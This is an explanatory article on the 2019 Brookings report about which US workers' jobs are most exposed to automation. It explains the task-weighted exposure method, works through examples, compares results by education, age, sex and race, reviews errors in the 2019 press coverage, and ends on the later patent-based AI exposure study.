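# Which workers the 2019 Brookings automation report found most exposed

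## How the 2019 report measured a group's exposure to automation

Automation is the use of machines for work that people would otherwise do. It affects some workers much more than others, because jobs such as fast-food cook, payroll clerk and schoolteacher involve very different tasks. In *Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019) estimated how large those differences could be in the United States. They found that young workers, workers without a bachelor's degree, men, and Hispanic, American Indian and Black workers held jobs with more automatable tasks than other workers. The meaning of this finding depends on their method, which is simple enough to redo by hand.

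The Brookings Institution, a nonprofit research organisation in Washington, published the report in January 2019 through its Metropolitan Policy Program. Mark Muro, a senior fellow in the program, wrote it with Robert Maxim and Jacob Whiton. Ian Hathaway contributed and advised on the analysis.

In the acknowledgements, the program thanks the Arconic Foundation, Bank of America, the Central Indiana Corporate Partnership and BioCrossroads, Microsoft, Mario Morino and Antoine van Agtmael for supporting the analysis and its wider work on metropolitan economies. It also thanks the Metropolitan Council, a network of business, civic and philanthropic leaders that gives it money and advice. At least one of these donors, Microsoft, sells the kind of technology the report covers. Brookings states that the conclusions are the authors' own.

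Muro and his co-authors thought public debate had swung from alarm about vanishing jobs to blanket reassurance, and they wanted to look beyond national totals to industries, places and groups of workers. They studied change within occupations rather than the net number of jobs gained or lost. Brookings' web summary, *Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, also makes this point near the top. Half of the analysis covers 1980 to 2016. All the figures on age, sex, race and education come from the other half, which looks ahead to 2030 and beyond.

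### The task model

The 2019 report builds on a task model that the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane advanced in the early 2000s. In this model, a job is a bundle of tasks to which a worker applies skills in exchange for a wage. Workers can take their skills to another job with a different bundle of tasks. Muro and colleagues give the example of a fast-food cashier and a groundskeeper, who may both have finished high school and earn about the same, but whose work has little in common. An economist who looked only at schooling or pay would miss that difference.

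Machines do best at routine tasks, meaning repetitive physical or mental work that follows explicit rules. They do worse at tasks that involve unpredictable surroundings, judgement or dealing with people. Most jobs include both kinds of task, so a machine usually takes over only part of a job.

An estimate of how many tasks machines could do is, by itself, a poor guide to how many people will lose their jobs. For example, cash machines took over simple transactions from bank tellers, but banks then opened more branches and offered new services, and the number of tellers grew.

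### From occupations to groups

The calculation needs a rating for every occupation, which Brookings got from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. The institute had rated more than 800 occupations for a 2017 study. Each rating, called the occupation's automation potential, is the share of its current tasks that demonstrated technology could technically perform. Operators of packaging and filling machines have a rating of 100 percent, payroll clerks 87 percent, retail salespeople 47 percent, registered nurses 29 percent and management analysts 4 percent. Low pay often goes with a high rating, but home health aides, who earned about $24,000 a year, have a rating of only 11 percent.

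All the later results depend on these ratings, which are judgements. In *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?*, published that November, Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019) described them as expert assessments that drew on long experience with robots and software and also covered several types of AI. The ratings reflect the period in which they were made. Application software developers, for instance, have a rating of 8 percent, whereas *Agents, robots, and us*, a later McKinsey Global Institute study, counts coding among the skills that automation could disrupt most.

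The other ingredient is the occupational mix of each group, that is, how its workers are distributed across occupations. For this the authors used the 2016 American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly household survey, which has records of people's occupations alongside their age, sex, race and education. Every worker in the survey takes the rating of his or her occupation, and the group's exposure is the average over its members:

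**exposure of a group = Σ (share of the group's workers in an occupation × automation potential of that occupation)**

The sum covers all occupations, and the shares add up to 100 percent. The methods chapter describes this weighting only for places and industries. For groups of workers, the chart credits cite the survey, and in the November follow-up Muro and colleagues describe a similar approach that includes employment-weighted averages for demographic groups.

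To illustrate the formula, suppose that two invented groups work in just three fields. The ratings below for these broad fields come from the report, though its actual calculation uses much narrower occupations.

| Field | Automation potential | Share of Group A | Share of Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and serving | 81% | 50% | 20% |
| Office and administrative support | 60% | 30% | 30% |
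| Education, training and library | 18% | 20% | 50% |
| **Exposure of the group** | | **62.1%** | **43.2%** |

For Group A the sum is 0.50 × 81 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.20 × 18, or 62.1. For Group B it is 0.20 × 81 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.50 × 18, or 43.2. Office work adds 18 points to both groups, so the whole difference comes from the 30 percent of workers who work in kitchens and dining rooms in Group A but in schools and libraries in Group B. That difference is 0.30 × (81 − 18), or 18.9 points.

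The report calculates a group's exposure from its members' occupations alone. A food preparation worker has a rating of 91 percent whether they are 19 or 60, and whether they work in a hospital kitchen or a roadside diner. Two groups with the same occupational mix would therefore have identical exposure, so any gap in the report between men and women, or between young and old workers, comes entirely from differences in occupational mix. The report makes the equivalent point about regions, whose estimates depend only on the industries and occupations found there because McKinsey rated occupations nationally.

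The method gives everyone in an occupation the same rating, so it can miss differences between groups. If the women in an office did more of the data entry than men with the same job title, their work would be more automatable than the men's, but the ratings would not show it. The averages also don't show whose tasks an employer would choose to automate first. The method is a reasonable way to describe where different groups work and how much of that work machines could do, but it cannot support claims about unequal treatment within an occupation.

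### Limits the authors set out

Muro and his co-authors call their estimates an upper bound, "perhaps even an extreme one", because an employer may leave a task to people long after a machine could do it. Cost, regulation and the difficulty of putting new systems into use all slow adoption, and they cite a McKinsey estimate that the United States had achieved only 18 percent of its "digital potential". They could not forecast how that gap would change. They suggest reading the figures as a measure of how much the tasks of a job may change, rather than as a prediction about employment or wages.

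The ratings also cover only the current tasks of current jobs. The report acknowledges that this is a large omission, since occupations with new job titles supplied half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2007. The formula has no term for workers moving into new kinds of work, so a group whose members did this readily could fare much better than its exposure suggests.

The report is even vaguer about timing. It defines the ratings as what machines could do "by 2030 or in next decades" and refers readers to McKinsey for anything more exact. McKinsey's researchers expected the technology to reach its full potential between 2040 and 2050. They expected adoption to pick up by 2045 and to be complete no earlier than 2065. On that schedule, a worker who was 20 in 2016 would be 49 before adoption picked up, and probably in a different occupation. Muro and colleagues find the slow pace somewhat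 reassuring because it leaves time to train young people for less automatable work.

As well as averages, the report gives the number of workers in occupations with high exposure, defined as an automation potential of 70 percent or more. These occupations accounted for about a quarter of US employment, or 36 million jobs, in 2016. The report acknowledges that the 70 percent cut-off has no theoretical basis and is "mostly arbitrary". It uses that figure because Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had done so in 2013 and many others had followed. But Frey and Osborne were measuring the probability that an occupation could be computerised, not the share of its tasks that could be automated. The report's own statistical tests pointed to a more realistic cut-off somewhere between 75 and 85 percent, although an endnote also describes a natural break in the ratings just above 70.

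The share of a group with high exposure can change a lot with the cutoff. In the invented example, 50 percent of Group A and 20 percent of Group B have high exposure, since only food preparation is above the cutoff. If the cutoff were 60 percent, office work would count too, and the shares would rise to 80 and 50 percent. At 85 percent, both would fall to zero. The averages of 62.1 and 43.2 percent don't depend on the cutoff, so they are a safer basis for comparing groups. High exposure also doesn't necessarily mean full automation. Only about 740,000 people, half a percent of the workforce, were in occupations with a rating of 100 percent.

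### The 46 percent average

It would be a mistake to compare each group's figure with the report's national average exposure of 46 percent of current tasks. Men average 42.6 percent and women 39.6 percent, and the average for both together has to lie between those two numbers, so it cannot be 46. The shares with high exposure have the same problem, at 25 percent of all employment nationally but 23.7 percent of men and 17 percent of women.

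The most likely explanation is that the report used two sets of employment data. For the national average, it applied McKinsey's ratings to employment figures from EMSI, a data vendor that builds on government statistics and sorts jobs into 784 occupations. For the groups, it used the household survey. If the two sources spread workers differently across occupations, or if the ratings had to be fitted to a different list of occupations, the averages would differ even with the same ratings. This is an inference from the credits under the charts and tables, but the age figures fit it. Workers aged 16 to 24 were a little over 9 percent of the workforce and had an average exposure of 49 percent, while every older age band averaged 40 or 41 percent. The average for the whole survey was therefore about 41 percent, well below the national average of 46 percent.

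A group's average exposure is comparable with other groups' averages and with the survey's overall average of about 41 percent. The national figure of 46 percent is based on EMSI data, so it is comparable with the averages for states and metropolitan areas, which use the same data. Black workers average 44 percent, above the survey average and the 40 percent for white workers, so they are more exposed than the typical worker. Comparing them with the national figure would wrongly suggest that they are less exposed. The same is true of men, whose average also falls between 41 and 46 percent.

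## Exposure by education, age, sex and race

In Muro and colleagues' figures, exposure to automation varies more by education than by age, sex or race. Average exposure in 2016 was 49 percent for workers without a bachelor's degree and 29 percent for those with one. That is a gap of 20 points, compared with 9 between young and prime-age workers, 8 between the most and least exposed racial or ethnic groups, and 3 between men and women.

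| Group | Average exposure | Share in high-exposure occupations (rated 70% or more) |
|---|---|---|
| **Education** | | |
| Less than high school | 54% | – |
| High school | 52% | – |
| Some college | 45% | – |
| Bachelor's degree | 31% | – |
| Graduate or professional degree | 25% | – |
| *All without a bachelor's degree* | 49% | 29% |
| *All with a bachelor's degree or higher* | 29% | 6% |
| **Age** | | |
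| 16 to 24 | 49% | nearly 30% |
| 25 to 54 | 40% | – |
| 55 to 64 | 41% | – |
| 65 and over | 40% | – |
| **Sex** | | |
| Men | 42.6% | 23.7% |
| Women | 39.6% | 17% |
| **Race and ethnicity** | | |
| Hispanic | 47% | – |
| American Indian | 45% | – |
| Black | 44% | – |
| White | 40% | – |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 39% | – |

A dash means that the report has no figure.

### Education

Average exposure is 52 percent for workers who finished high school and 54 percent for those who did not. It drops much more with a bachelor's degree, from 45 percent to 31 percent.

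Workers with less education are more exposed because the jobs that require a degree tend to be less exposed. Of the 22 broad occupation groups Muro and colleagues list, the nine with the highest ratings, from food service (81 percent) down to healthcare support (40), typically require less than a bachelor's degree. The four with the lowest ratings typically require one: business and finance (14 percent), education (18), architecture and engineering (19), and the arts and media (20).

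The pattern has exceptions. Cleaning and grounds maintenance comes next at 21 percent, even though few of those jobs require a degree. Legal occupations are at 38 percent, although they typically require a degree and pay $106,000 on average.

The report also gives education figures of 55 and 24 percent, which are easy to confuse with 49 and 29. The first pair groups jobs by the education they typically require, while the second groups workers by the education they have. A graduate who waits tables raises the average for graduates, but the job counts among those that need no degree. A manager who never finished college lowers the average for workers without degrees. Such mismatches help explain why the gap is 31 points between kinds of job and only 20 between kinds of worker. The two pairs also use different employment data, which may account for some of the difference.

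Brookings' own article about the report, *Automation won't bring an apocalypse*, mixes the two measures. It compares the 49 percent average for workers without a degree with 24 percent for workers with one. The correct figure for workers with a degree is 29 percent, so the article overstates the gap by 5 points.

### Age

Workers aged 16 to 24 were more exposed than older workers, and exposure hardly changes after the age of 25. Muro and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to food service. Young people were slightly more than 9 percent of the workforce but over 29 percent of workers in food preparation and serving, which has the highest exposure rating of any occupation group and the lowest average pay. Across the six occupation groups with ratings of about 50 percent or more, the share of young workers employed was 48 percent, compared with 34 percent of prime-age workers.

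The report doesn't estimate how much of the nine-point gap comes from food service, but a rough calculation is possible using the share of each age group that worked in the field. The 2016 figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*, which comes from a different government household survey. Food service employed 3.28 million of the 18.99 million workers aged 16 to 24, or 17.3 percent. Among those aged 25 to 54, it employed 4.29 million of 98.0 million, or 4.4 percent.

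Two assumptions are also necessary. One is that food service workers of every age have the field's average rating of 81 percent, though the detailed jobs within it vary. The other is that, if young people had been no more likely than their elders to work in food service, the rest would have held jobs with the prime-age average of 40 percent. Then:

**points due to food service = (17.3% − 4.4%) × (81 − 40) ≈ 5.3**

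That is almost 60 percent of the gap. Leaving food service workers out of both age groups lowers the averages to about 42.3 percent for young workers and 38.1 percent for prime-age workers. The gap shrinks to 4.2 points, which leaves 4.8 points for food service. By either method, food service accounts for somewhat more than half of the gap.

The result depends heavily on the size of food service. In the household survey, it employed 5.6 percent of all workers. A separate Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers counted 13.0 million food service jobs in May 2016, about 9.2 percent of the total. With that share and the same tilt towards the young, food service would account for about 8.6 points, nearly the whole gap. The household figure is the better match because Brookings averaged over people. The employer survey counts jobs, so it can count a person with two jobs twice, and it leaves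 out the self-employed.

The household survey doesn't match the report exactly either. In the survey, young people make up 12.5 percent of all workers and 38 percent of food service workers, so Muro and his co-authors may have defined the workforce more narrowly. But the ratio between the two percentages is about three to one in both sources, and the estimate depends more on that ratio than on the percentages.

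Some of the remaining gap comes from jobs that young people seldom hold. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 3 percent of workers aged 16 to 24 were managers, compared with 12 percent of those aged 25 to 54. Management has a rating of 23 percent, and the same arithmetic attributes about 1.5 points of the gap to it. People rarely become managers at 20, so this part of the gap reflects young workers' stage of life.

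The age finding depends heavily on McKinsey's rating for food service. If that rating of 81 percent were 10 points too high, the average for young workers would fall by 1.7 points and the average for prime-age workers by 0.4. The gap would still be well over 7 points, so a moderate error would not change the finding.

### Sex

Men held over 70 percent of production jobs, over 80 percent of transportation jobs and over 90 percent of construction and installation jobs. Production has an exposure rating of 79 percent, compared with 55 percent for transportation, 50 percent for construction and 49 percent for installation and repair. Women held over 70 percent of jobs in health care, personal services and education, where ratings range from 18 to 40 percent.

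Clerical work narrows the gap between men and women. Women held 70 percent of office and administrative jobs, which have a rating of 60 percent, and Muro and colleagues expect software to change those jobs considerably. They call this a "counterpoise" to men's exposure but do not estimate its size. Office and administrative support was the biggest of the 22 occupation groups in the household survey, with 17.7 million workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* puts women at 46.8 percent of all workers, which implies that roughly 17 percent of employed women and 7 percent of employed men did clerical work. Without those workers, the averages would be about 41 percent for men and 35 percent for women, and the gap would be twice as wide. The small difference between the sexes therefore hides two large, separate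 areas of exposure, one in factories and the other in offices.

The gap looks bigger in high-exposure occupations, which employed 23.7 percent of men and 17 percent of women. The 70 percent cut-off is probably part of the reason, because most production work is above it, while much clerical work falls somewhat below it and isn't counted.

The heading over these results says the "gravest disruptions" will affect men, young workers and underrepresented groups, but a page later the report says men may face "slightly more change" than women. The numbers support the milder wording. A three-point difference between men and women in the share of tasks that machines could do is hard to call grave, particularly when a single rating, for clerical work, offsets so much of it. The heading is easier to defend for young workers, nearly 30 percent of whom were in high-exposure occupations. It omits the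 largest gap, which is by education, because the report presents those results under a different finding.

### Race and ethnicity

Muro and colleagues attribute the high Hispanic average mainly to construction. Hispanic workers were 15.5 percent of the labour force but 32.6 percent of workers in construction and extraction, where machines could do about half of the tasks. They also held less than 10 percent of jobs in education and in management. The executive summary also cites agriculture, which has a rating of 56 percent.

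Construction explains only about half a point of the 6-point gap between Hispanic workers and the survey average. The field employed 5.2 percent of all workers in the household survey, and the report's proportions imply that it employed about 11 percent of Hispanic workers. But its rating of 50 percent is only 9 points above the survey average of about 41, so even a large concentration of workers there can't raise a group's average very far. Agriculture employed less than 1 percent of workers and also adds little.

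The jobs that Hispanic workers did not hold account for more of the gap. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics table, Hispanic workers were 16.7 percent of all workers but 9.9 percent of managers and 10 percent of workers in education. Those two fields have ratings of 23 and 18 percent, and low Hispanic employment in them adds about 1.4 points to the gap. Most of the gap must come from other occupations. Food service and production are plausible sources because their ratings are far above average, but the report's chart of occupations by race shows the shares as bars without numbers.

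Black workers were overrepresented in transportation, which has a rating of 55 percent and raises their average. They were also overrepresented in healthcare support (40 percent), protective services such as security (36) and personal care (34), which lower it. Muro and his co-authors use these service jobs to explain why the Black average is lower than the Hispanic one, but they do not explain why it is higher than the white average. Part of the reason is again underrepresentation in management. Black workers were 11.9 percent of the workforce but 7.5 percent of managers, and that shortfall contributes about 0.8 of the 3 points by which their exposure exceeds the survey average.

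The authors name no occupations to explain the low average for Asian and Pacific Islander workers. Software development may be part of the reason. Asian workers were 6.1 percent of the workforce in the Bureau's table but 35.7 percent of software developers, and the rating for application developers was only 8 percent.

The American Indian figure is the hardest to interpret. At 45 percent it is the second highest of the five, but it appears only in the executive summary and a chart. The main discussion of race covers Hispanic, Black, white and Asian workers without mentioning it, and the authors name no occupation that might explain it. Their chart of occupations by race divides workers into white, Hispanic, Black, Asian and other, with no separate category for American Indian workers. The Bureau's table has no column for them either. Finding out which jobs account for the 45 percent would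 require the survey's individual records.

### Two meanings of "routine"

The two halves of the report define "routine" differently, so whether the exposed groups work in routine-heavy occupations depends on which definition is used.

For the years 1980 to 2016, Muro and colleagues follow the economists David Autor and David Dorn in placing each occupation in one of three categories according to its main tasks. Autor and Dorn drew on a US Department of Labor dictionary that describes the tasks in each occupation. Routine occupations include clerical and factory jobs. Abstract occupations, such as management, require problem solving and persuasion. Manual occupations, such as construction, transportation and service work, require dexterity and adapting to physical surroundings or to people.

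By this measure, many of the jobs that explain the group averages involved relatively little routine work. The authors' examples include waiters, carpenters, electricians, and bus and taxi drivers, whose jobs had been fairly safe from automation for 30 years. Food service was one of the low-wage fields that grew most in places where routine work had been common, and it employed some people who would otherwise have had factory or clerical jobs.

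In the forward-looking half of the report, "routine" is used more loosely, to mean something close to "predictable". The executive summary lists food preparation and transportation alongside office work and production as examples of jobs with vulnerable routine tasks, and a later chapter refers to "routine-manual occupations" in manufacturing, transport and food service. The meaning is looser because McKinsey's analysts were judging what newer machines could do, including physical tasks that earlier ones could not.

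The difference between the historical measure and the forward-looking ratings matters most for young workers. Their exposure comes largely from a field that is classed as manual in the historical measure but ranks at the very top of the forward-looking ratings. Past automation therefore offers little direct evidence that their jobs will change as the ratings suggest. The evidence is stronger for production and clerical workers, whose jobs are exposed by both measures and were already declining.

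A comparison based on the older categories of routine work could have shown a smaller gap between men and women, or shown that women were more exposed. Those categories count clerical work, done mostly by women, as routine, but not driving or construction, done mostly by men. The executive summary's phrase "more automatable occupations" more accurately describes what the group averages measure.

### Uncertainty and overlap

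Muro and colleagues give no margins of error for these groups. This hardly matters for men and women, because a national survey includes so many of both, but the average for American Indian workers is less certain because they are a far smaller group. The one-point difference between American Indian and Black workers could also have been anywhere from almost zero to almost two points before rounding. Margins of error would not account for mistakes in McKinsey's ratings, which could shift a group's average by more than sampling error does.

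The groups also overlap. Few people under 22 have had time to finish a bachelor's degree, so the age gap is partly an education gap. Education could also explain part of the gaps by race, but the report does not compare, for example, Hispanic and white workers with the same schooling. It also has no figures for combinations such as young Hispanic men. Adding the amounts by which the young, Hispanic and male averages exceed the survey average to that average would suggest an exposure of about 57 percent for them, but this would count some jobs more than once, because a 20-year-old Hispanic man who works as a cook raises all three averages.

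## How the authors and the press presented the gaps in 2019

Muro and colleagues concluded that automation could worsen existing inequalities by sex, age, education and race unless workers had help adapting. The argument is strongest for education and race, because the more exposed groups already tend to earn less. It is weaker for sex, because men earn more than women on average and disruption that mainly affected men would not obviously widen the gap.

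### The remedies

The authors advised against slowing automation. They wanted the country to embrace new technology, keep unemployment low so that people who lost their jobs could find new ones, and spend much more on helping workers adapt. Most of their proposals were for workers in general, but several would matter most to highly exposed groups.

Workers without a bachelor's degree would gain most from the proposals on training. These included tax credits for employers who train their staff, and training savings accounts that workers could keep when they changed jobs. Governments would pay into the accounts of people on low incomes. Community colleges would teach more of the software that local employers use, from spreadsheets to medical billing systems. The authors also wanted schools and colleges to do more for women and minorities in computing. Only 18 percent of computer science graduates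 were women, fewer than 10 percent were Latino, and 5 percent were Black.

The largest proposal was a Universal Adjustment Benefit for displaced workers, those who lose a job because their employer closes, moves or eliminates the position. It would automatically enrol them in career counselling and provide retraining and income support. The United States already had a fairly generous programme of this kind, but only for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Over half of its participants received training, compared with 12 percent in the main programme for other workers. Muro and his co-authors saw no reason to treat workers replaced by machines worse than those replaced by imports. They also wanted every state to offer at least six months of unemployment benefits, with up to two years of support for people in training.

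This benefit would suit a 45-year-old payroll clerk better than a 17-year-old looking for a first job. If a restaurant installs ordering kiosks and stops hiring teenagers, nobody qualifies because nobody has been laid off. The authors' proposals for paid internships, apprenticeships and co-ops, in which students alternate between study and paid work, better address the problem young workers face.

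For people in low-paid service jobs, the report recommended a larger Earned Income Tax Credit, a federal tax refund that tops up low wages. The authors wanted to raise the credit for workers without children, who received much less than parents did. They also proposed wage insurance, which covers part of the loss when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. The only existing scheme was for workers aged 55 and over who had lost their jobs because of trade, so a universal version would have opened it to younger people.

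A month later, Maxim and Muro (2019) argued for these policies again in *Automation and AI will disrupt the American labor force*. They expected the next phases of automation to be manageable for most workers, but warned that the 36 million people in high-exposure occupations could lose their jobs and that the problem would not "sort itself out on its own". President Trump had just signed an executive order on AI that asked a government committee for recommendations on education and workforce development, and Maxim and Muro offered their agenda as a starting point. They introduced the problem with the national total rather than the gaps between groups.

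### What Muro told interviewers

Muro discussed those gaps in February on a Brookings podcast, *How automation and AI are redefining work* (2019). He said he and his co-authors "hadn't really thought through" the high exposure of young workers before they saw the results. He was worried about ordering kiosks at chains such as Panera and McDonald's, because many people get their first experience of work in food service.

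Muro made a more specific suggestion in *Automation, Jobs, and Education*, an Education Week article (Herold, 2019). He wanted colleges to expand paid internships and co-ops because many students could not afford unpaid ones, or paid their bills with food-service jobs while doing them. He also favoured hiring people for demonstrated skills rather than degrees, although he thought this would require a fundamental change in American culture. Such hiring would directly help workers without a degree, if employers adopted it.

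Muro told the podcast's host that Latino, African American and Native American workers had significantly higher exposure, often because of low educational attainment. That explanation is plausible, but the report did not test it. He was more cautious about the difference between men and women, calling it "a couple of points" and "not a massive gap". He thought men would probably have to move into caring jobs, which many had been reluctant to take.

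Muro said in the same interview that the ratings measured change and stress at work, not necessarily joblessness. He was less careful elsewhere, calling the ratings "probabilities", although they are shares of tasks, and inviting listeners to look up the "top line worry figures" for their region and job.

Maxim appears to have made no statement of his own in 2019 on age, race or Native American workers. He is Mashpee Wampanoag and, according to Brookings, now leads its metropolitan program's work on tribal economies. He has also written about the exclusion of Native Americans from economic data. The January report's unexplained American Indian average illustrates this problem. Inverse cited him in Benson's *It's not just factories. A.I is coming for white-collar jobs too*, but on the authors' later report on AI.

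### What the coverage emphasised

Several outlets led with the national total or differences between places and covered the demographic gaps later. The Associated Press story, which The Christian Science Monitor ran as *As AI advances in multiple industries, workers need new job skills*, began with the quarter of US jobs that had high exposure. The Los Angeles Times contrasted Riverside and Modesto with San Francisco and San Jose in *Automation is a bigger threat to inland California workers, study finds*. In Iowa, The Gazette published a shortened version as *Degree of automation threat depends on race, education, and where you live* (2019).

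Sherman's Fortune article, *A.I. and Automation Will Hit Low-Skill Jobs and Trump Swing States Hardest* (2019), began with politics. Dennin's Inverse article, *Production, Food, and Transportation Jobs Will Be Replaced First*, began with occupations and then turned to what he called surprising demographic factors. CityLab gave the fullest account of the report's historical half.

| Outlet | Led with | Demographic groups covered | Left out | Upper-bound caveat |
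|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, in The Christian Science Monitor | A quarter of US jobs | Young workers | Race; the report's figures for men and women | No |
| Los Angeles Times | Inland and coastal California | Education, sex, age, race | American Indian workers | No, but an outside researcher mentioned the slow timeline |
| The Gazette's version of the Los Angeles Times story | Race, education and place | Education, sex, age, race | American Indian workers | No |
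| Fortune (Sherman) | Low-skill jobs and swing states | None | Age, sex, race | No |
| Inverse (Dennin) | Occupations | Education, age, sex; Hispanic and Asian workers | Black and American Indian workers | No |
| Education Week (Herold) | Young workers and schools | Age and education | Figures by sex and race | No |
| CityLab | Uneven effects on people and places | "Young, male workers of color" | Figures for any group | In general terms |

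None of these articles described the estimates as an upper bound. CityLab came closest, with a paragraph on what the authors could not predict, including how fast employers would adopt the technology.

Leading with place made sense for a California newspaper, because exposure ranged from 39 to 50 percent across the country's 100 largest metropolitan areas. It made less sense for Fortune's national story about swing states, because state averages ranged only from 42.4 to 48.7 percent. The Heartland, a group of 19 mostly Midwestern and Southern states, averaged 47 percent, compared with 45 percent for the rest of the country. That two-point gap is smaller than the gap between men and women, and a tenth of the gap between workers with and without a degree.

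None of the seven versions included the American Indian average. The Los Angeles Times may have omitted it because of the report's layout. The newspaper quoted a passage on Hispanic construction workers from the report's main discussion of race, which does not include that average.

Women's office jobs also received little attention. The Associated Press quoted the economist Matias Cortes on women clerical workers hurt by past automation, but the other articles did not connect clerical automation with women. A month after the report, New America's *The Future of Work for Women* (2019) made the broader criticism that most news stories about automation featured white men, typically truck drivers and factory workers.

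CityLab's phrase "young, male workers of color" combines three groups for which the report gives separate averages. The report has no figure for workers who belong to all three. The phrase also suggests that such workers fill most of the exposed jobs. They were overrepresented in some of those jobs, but about 70 percent of food service workers were 25 or older, and two-thirds of construction workers were not Hispanic.

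### Errors in the coverage

The most serious mistake was to treat exposure as a forecast of job losses. Wired's headline said robots "will take jobs", which cannot be concluded from the ratings. Quartz's *Automation will change every job* said a quarter of occupations were at high risk of "losing jobs". The report's figure is a quarter of employment, and it measures high exposure, not job losses. Sherman wrote about the retraining needed to prevent "enormous levels of unemployment", but Muro and colleagues thought automation would probably have only a muted effect on total employment.

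Other errors changed the comparison between groups. The Los Angeles Times reported that about half of workers aged 24 and younger were in jobs "subject to automation", compared with about a third of older workers. The underlying figures, 48 and 34 percent, are the shares of young and prime-age workers in six broad occupation groups with average ratings of about 50 percent or more. Those groups include many occupations with lower ratings, and almost every job is subject to some automation. The share of young workers in high-exposure occupations, nearly 30 percent, would have been a better figure. The Gazette repeated the Times's mistake and added a small one by changing "24 and younger" to "under age 24".

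The same story also misreported a share of tasks as a share of workers. It reported that machines could do the tasks of "more than half of" payroll clerks, delivery drivers, network support specialists and medical assistants. Machines could actually do more than half of the tasks in each job, from 54 percent for medical assistants to 87 percent for payroll clerks.

Dennin put young people's share of food service jobs at 24 percent instead of 29 percent. A bigger problem is his claim that no demographic group was more disproportionately susceptible than working men. Men's average of 42.6 percent was lower than the averages for Black, American Indian, Hispanic and young workers, and Dennin had just written that young people seemed to face the highest risk. He also likened the Universal Adjustment Benefit, which was for people who had lost a job, to a universal basic income, which goes to everyone.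 The authors had warned against this comparison.

In Education Week, Herold gave the age range of young workers as 18 to 24 instead of 16 to 24, leaving out 16- and 17-year-olds, many of them students at the high schools where his readers work. He also gave home health aides a rating of 8 percent instead of 11. For teaching he used 27 percent, the average for the whole education industry, including its office and kitchen staff. The rating for education, training and library occupations is 18 percent, so his figure made teachers look more exposed than they were.

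The largest numerical error appeared in a trade magazine. Refrigerated & Frozen Foods' *Report forecasts automation's impact on U.S. workforce through 2030* (2019) described occupations that don't require a bachelor's degree as "a staggering 229% more susceptible" than those that do. The two averages are 55 and 24 percent:

**55 ÷ 24 ≈ 2.29, which is 129 percent more**

The article reads like a press release, with a prepared quotation from Muro and a list of key findings, so the mistake may have started at Brookings.

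### How far the report invited stronger headlines

Some of the errors came from the report's own wording. In the executive summary, which Brookings also published separately, Muro and colleagues listed jobs in office administration, production, transportation and food preparation, and then wrote that over 70 percent of the tasks in "such jobs" were potentially automatable. That is true of many individual occupations in those fields, but office work as a whole has a rating of 60 percent and transportation 55. Dennin wrote that 70 to 100 percent of the tasks in production, food service and transportation jobs were likely to be automated, a mistake anyone relying on the summary could easily have made.

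The separate summary also lacks the upper-bound caveat, which is on page 20 of the full report. The summary says that a quarter of employment "will face high exposure" and describes young people as "facing the most disruption". The full report's heading on demographic groups says they will face the "gravest disruptions". Brookings goes further in its article about the findings, writing that these groups "will bear the brunt" of the change.

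Even the full report sometimes presented its upper-bound estimates as forecasts. The methods chapter describes the figures as "what is possible—not what is likely", but in the policy chapter the authors wrote of a quarter of workers "projected to see" 70 percent of their task content disappear, and concluded that millions would face dislocation and spells of unemployment.

Muro's remarks to reporters also made the change sound closer. He told the Associated Press that it could take "a few years or it could be two decades", and that highly exposed workers would have to retrain or change jobs "fast". The McKinsey timeline in the report showed adoption picking up by 2045, and the authors had suggested thinking about preparation in generations rather than years. Muro had a reason for urgency, because he expected employers to automate faster in the next recession. But the Associated Press could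 hardly have inferred the longer timeline from his remarks.

Much of the coverage was arguably fair. The Los Angeles Times correctly reported the averages for men, women and four racial and ethnic groups, and quoted researchers who thought Brookings was too cautious or that AI's benefits were large. The Associated Press told readers that most workers would be able to adapt without losing their jobs. Reporters also had good reason to trust the executive summary and the lead author's description of his work.

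That defence does not cover the headlines about lost jobs. Even the short item in Refrigerated & Frozen Foods said that the authors had studied occupational change rather than net job losses, so lack of space was a poor excuse for leaving out the distinction.

The authors titled one chart "Most jobs are not highly susceptible to automation", and Gizmodo Australia suggested "Most jobs are reasonably-to-very susceptible to automation" instead. Both titles fit the data, because 75 percent of jobs had low or medium exposure and 61 percent had medium or high exposure.

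## What later studies found about the same groups

In November 2019, ten months after the automation report, Muro and colleagues published a second report, which covered only AI and reversed most of the first report's findings about groups. It found that the most exposed workers were graduates, people in mid-career, and white and Asian American workers. Men were the only group on the more exposed side in both reports.

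### The patent method

AI was too new for expert ratings like McKinsey's. Half of all AI patents had appeared within the previous five years, and few firms used it, so Muro and his co-authors took their scores from Michael Webb, a doctoral student at Stanford University. Webb had compared what inventors were patenting with what workers do.

Webb picked out 16,400 patents with terms such as "neural network" in the title or abstract. An algorithm extracted 8,000 pairs of a verb and its object from the titles, so "Method for diagnosing diseases" became *diagnose, disease*. He extracted pairs in the same way from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation. A doctor's task of interpreting tests to diagnose a patient's condition became *interpret, test* and *diagnose, condition*. An occupation got a high score if its pairs were common in the patents, and frequent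 or important tasks counted for more. The average score is zero, and one unit is a standard deviation, a measure of how much occupations typically differ.

Better-paid and better-educated workers came out as more exposed because the most common verbs in the patents included *recognize*, *predict* and *detect*, and analysts and managers spend much of their time spotting patterns and making predictions. Market research analysts scored 3.03 and sales managers 2.77, while restaurant cooks scored −1.37. But some manual work also scored highly. Farming, fishing and forestry had the highest score of the 22 occupation groups (1.48), and production was well above average (0.84), probably because factories were starting to use AI to control robots and detect defects.

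| Group | Average AI exposure score, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.00 |
| High school | 0.04 |
| Some college | 0.03 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.21 |
| Graduate or professional degree | 0.15 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | −0.10 |
| Aged 25 to 54 | 0.13 |
| Aged 55 to 64 | 0.10 |
| Aged 65 and over | −0.03 |
| Men | 0.22 |
| Women | −0.06 |
| Asian American | 0.19 |
| White | 0.10 |
| Hispanic | 0.04 |
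| Black | 0.02 |

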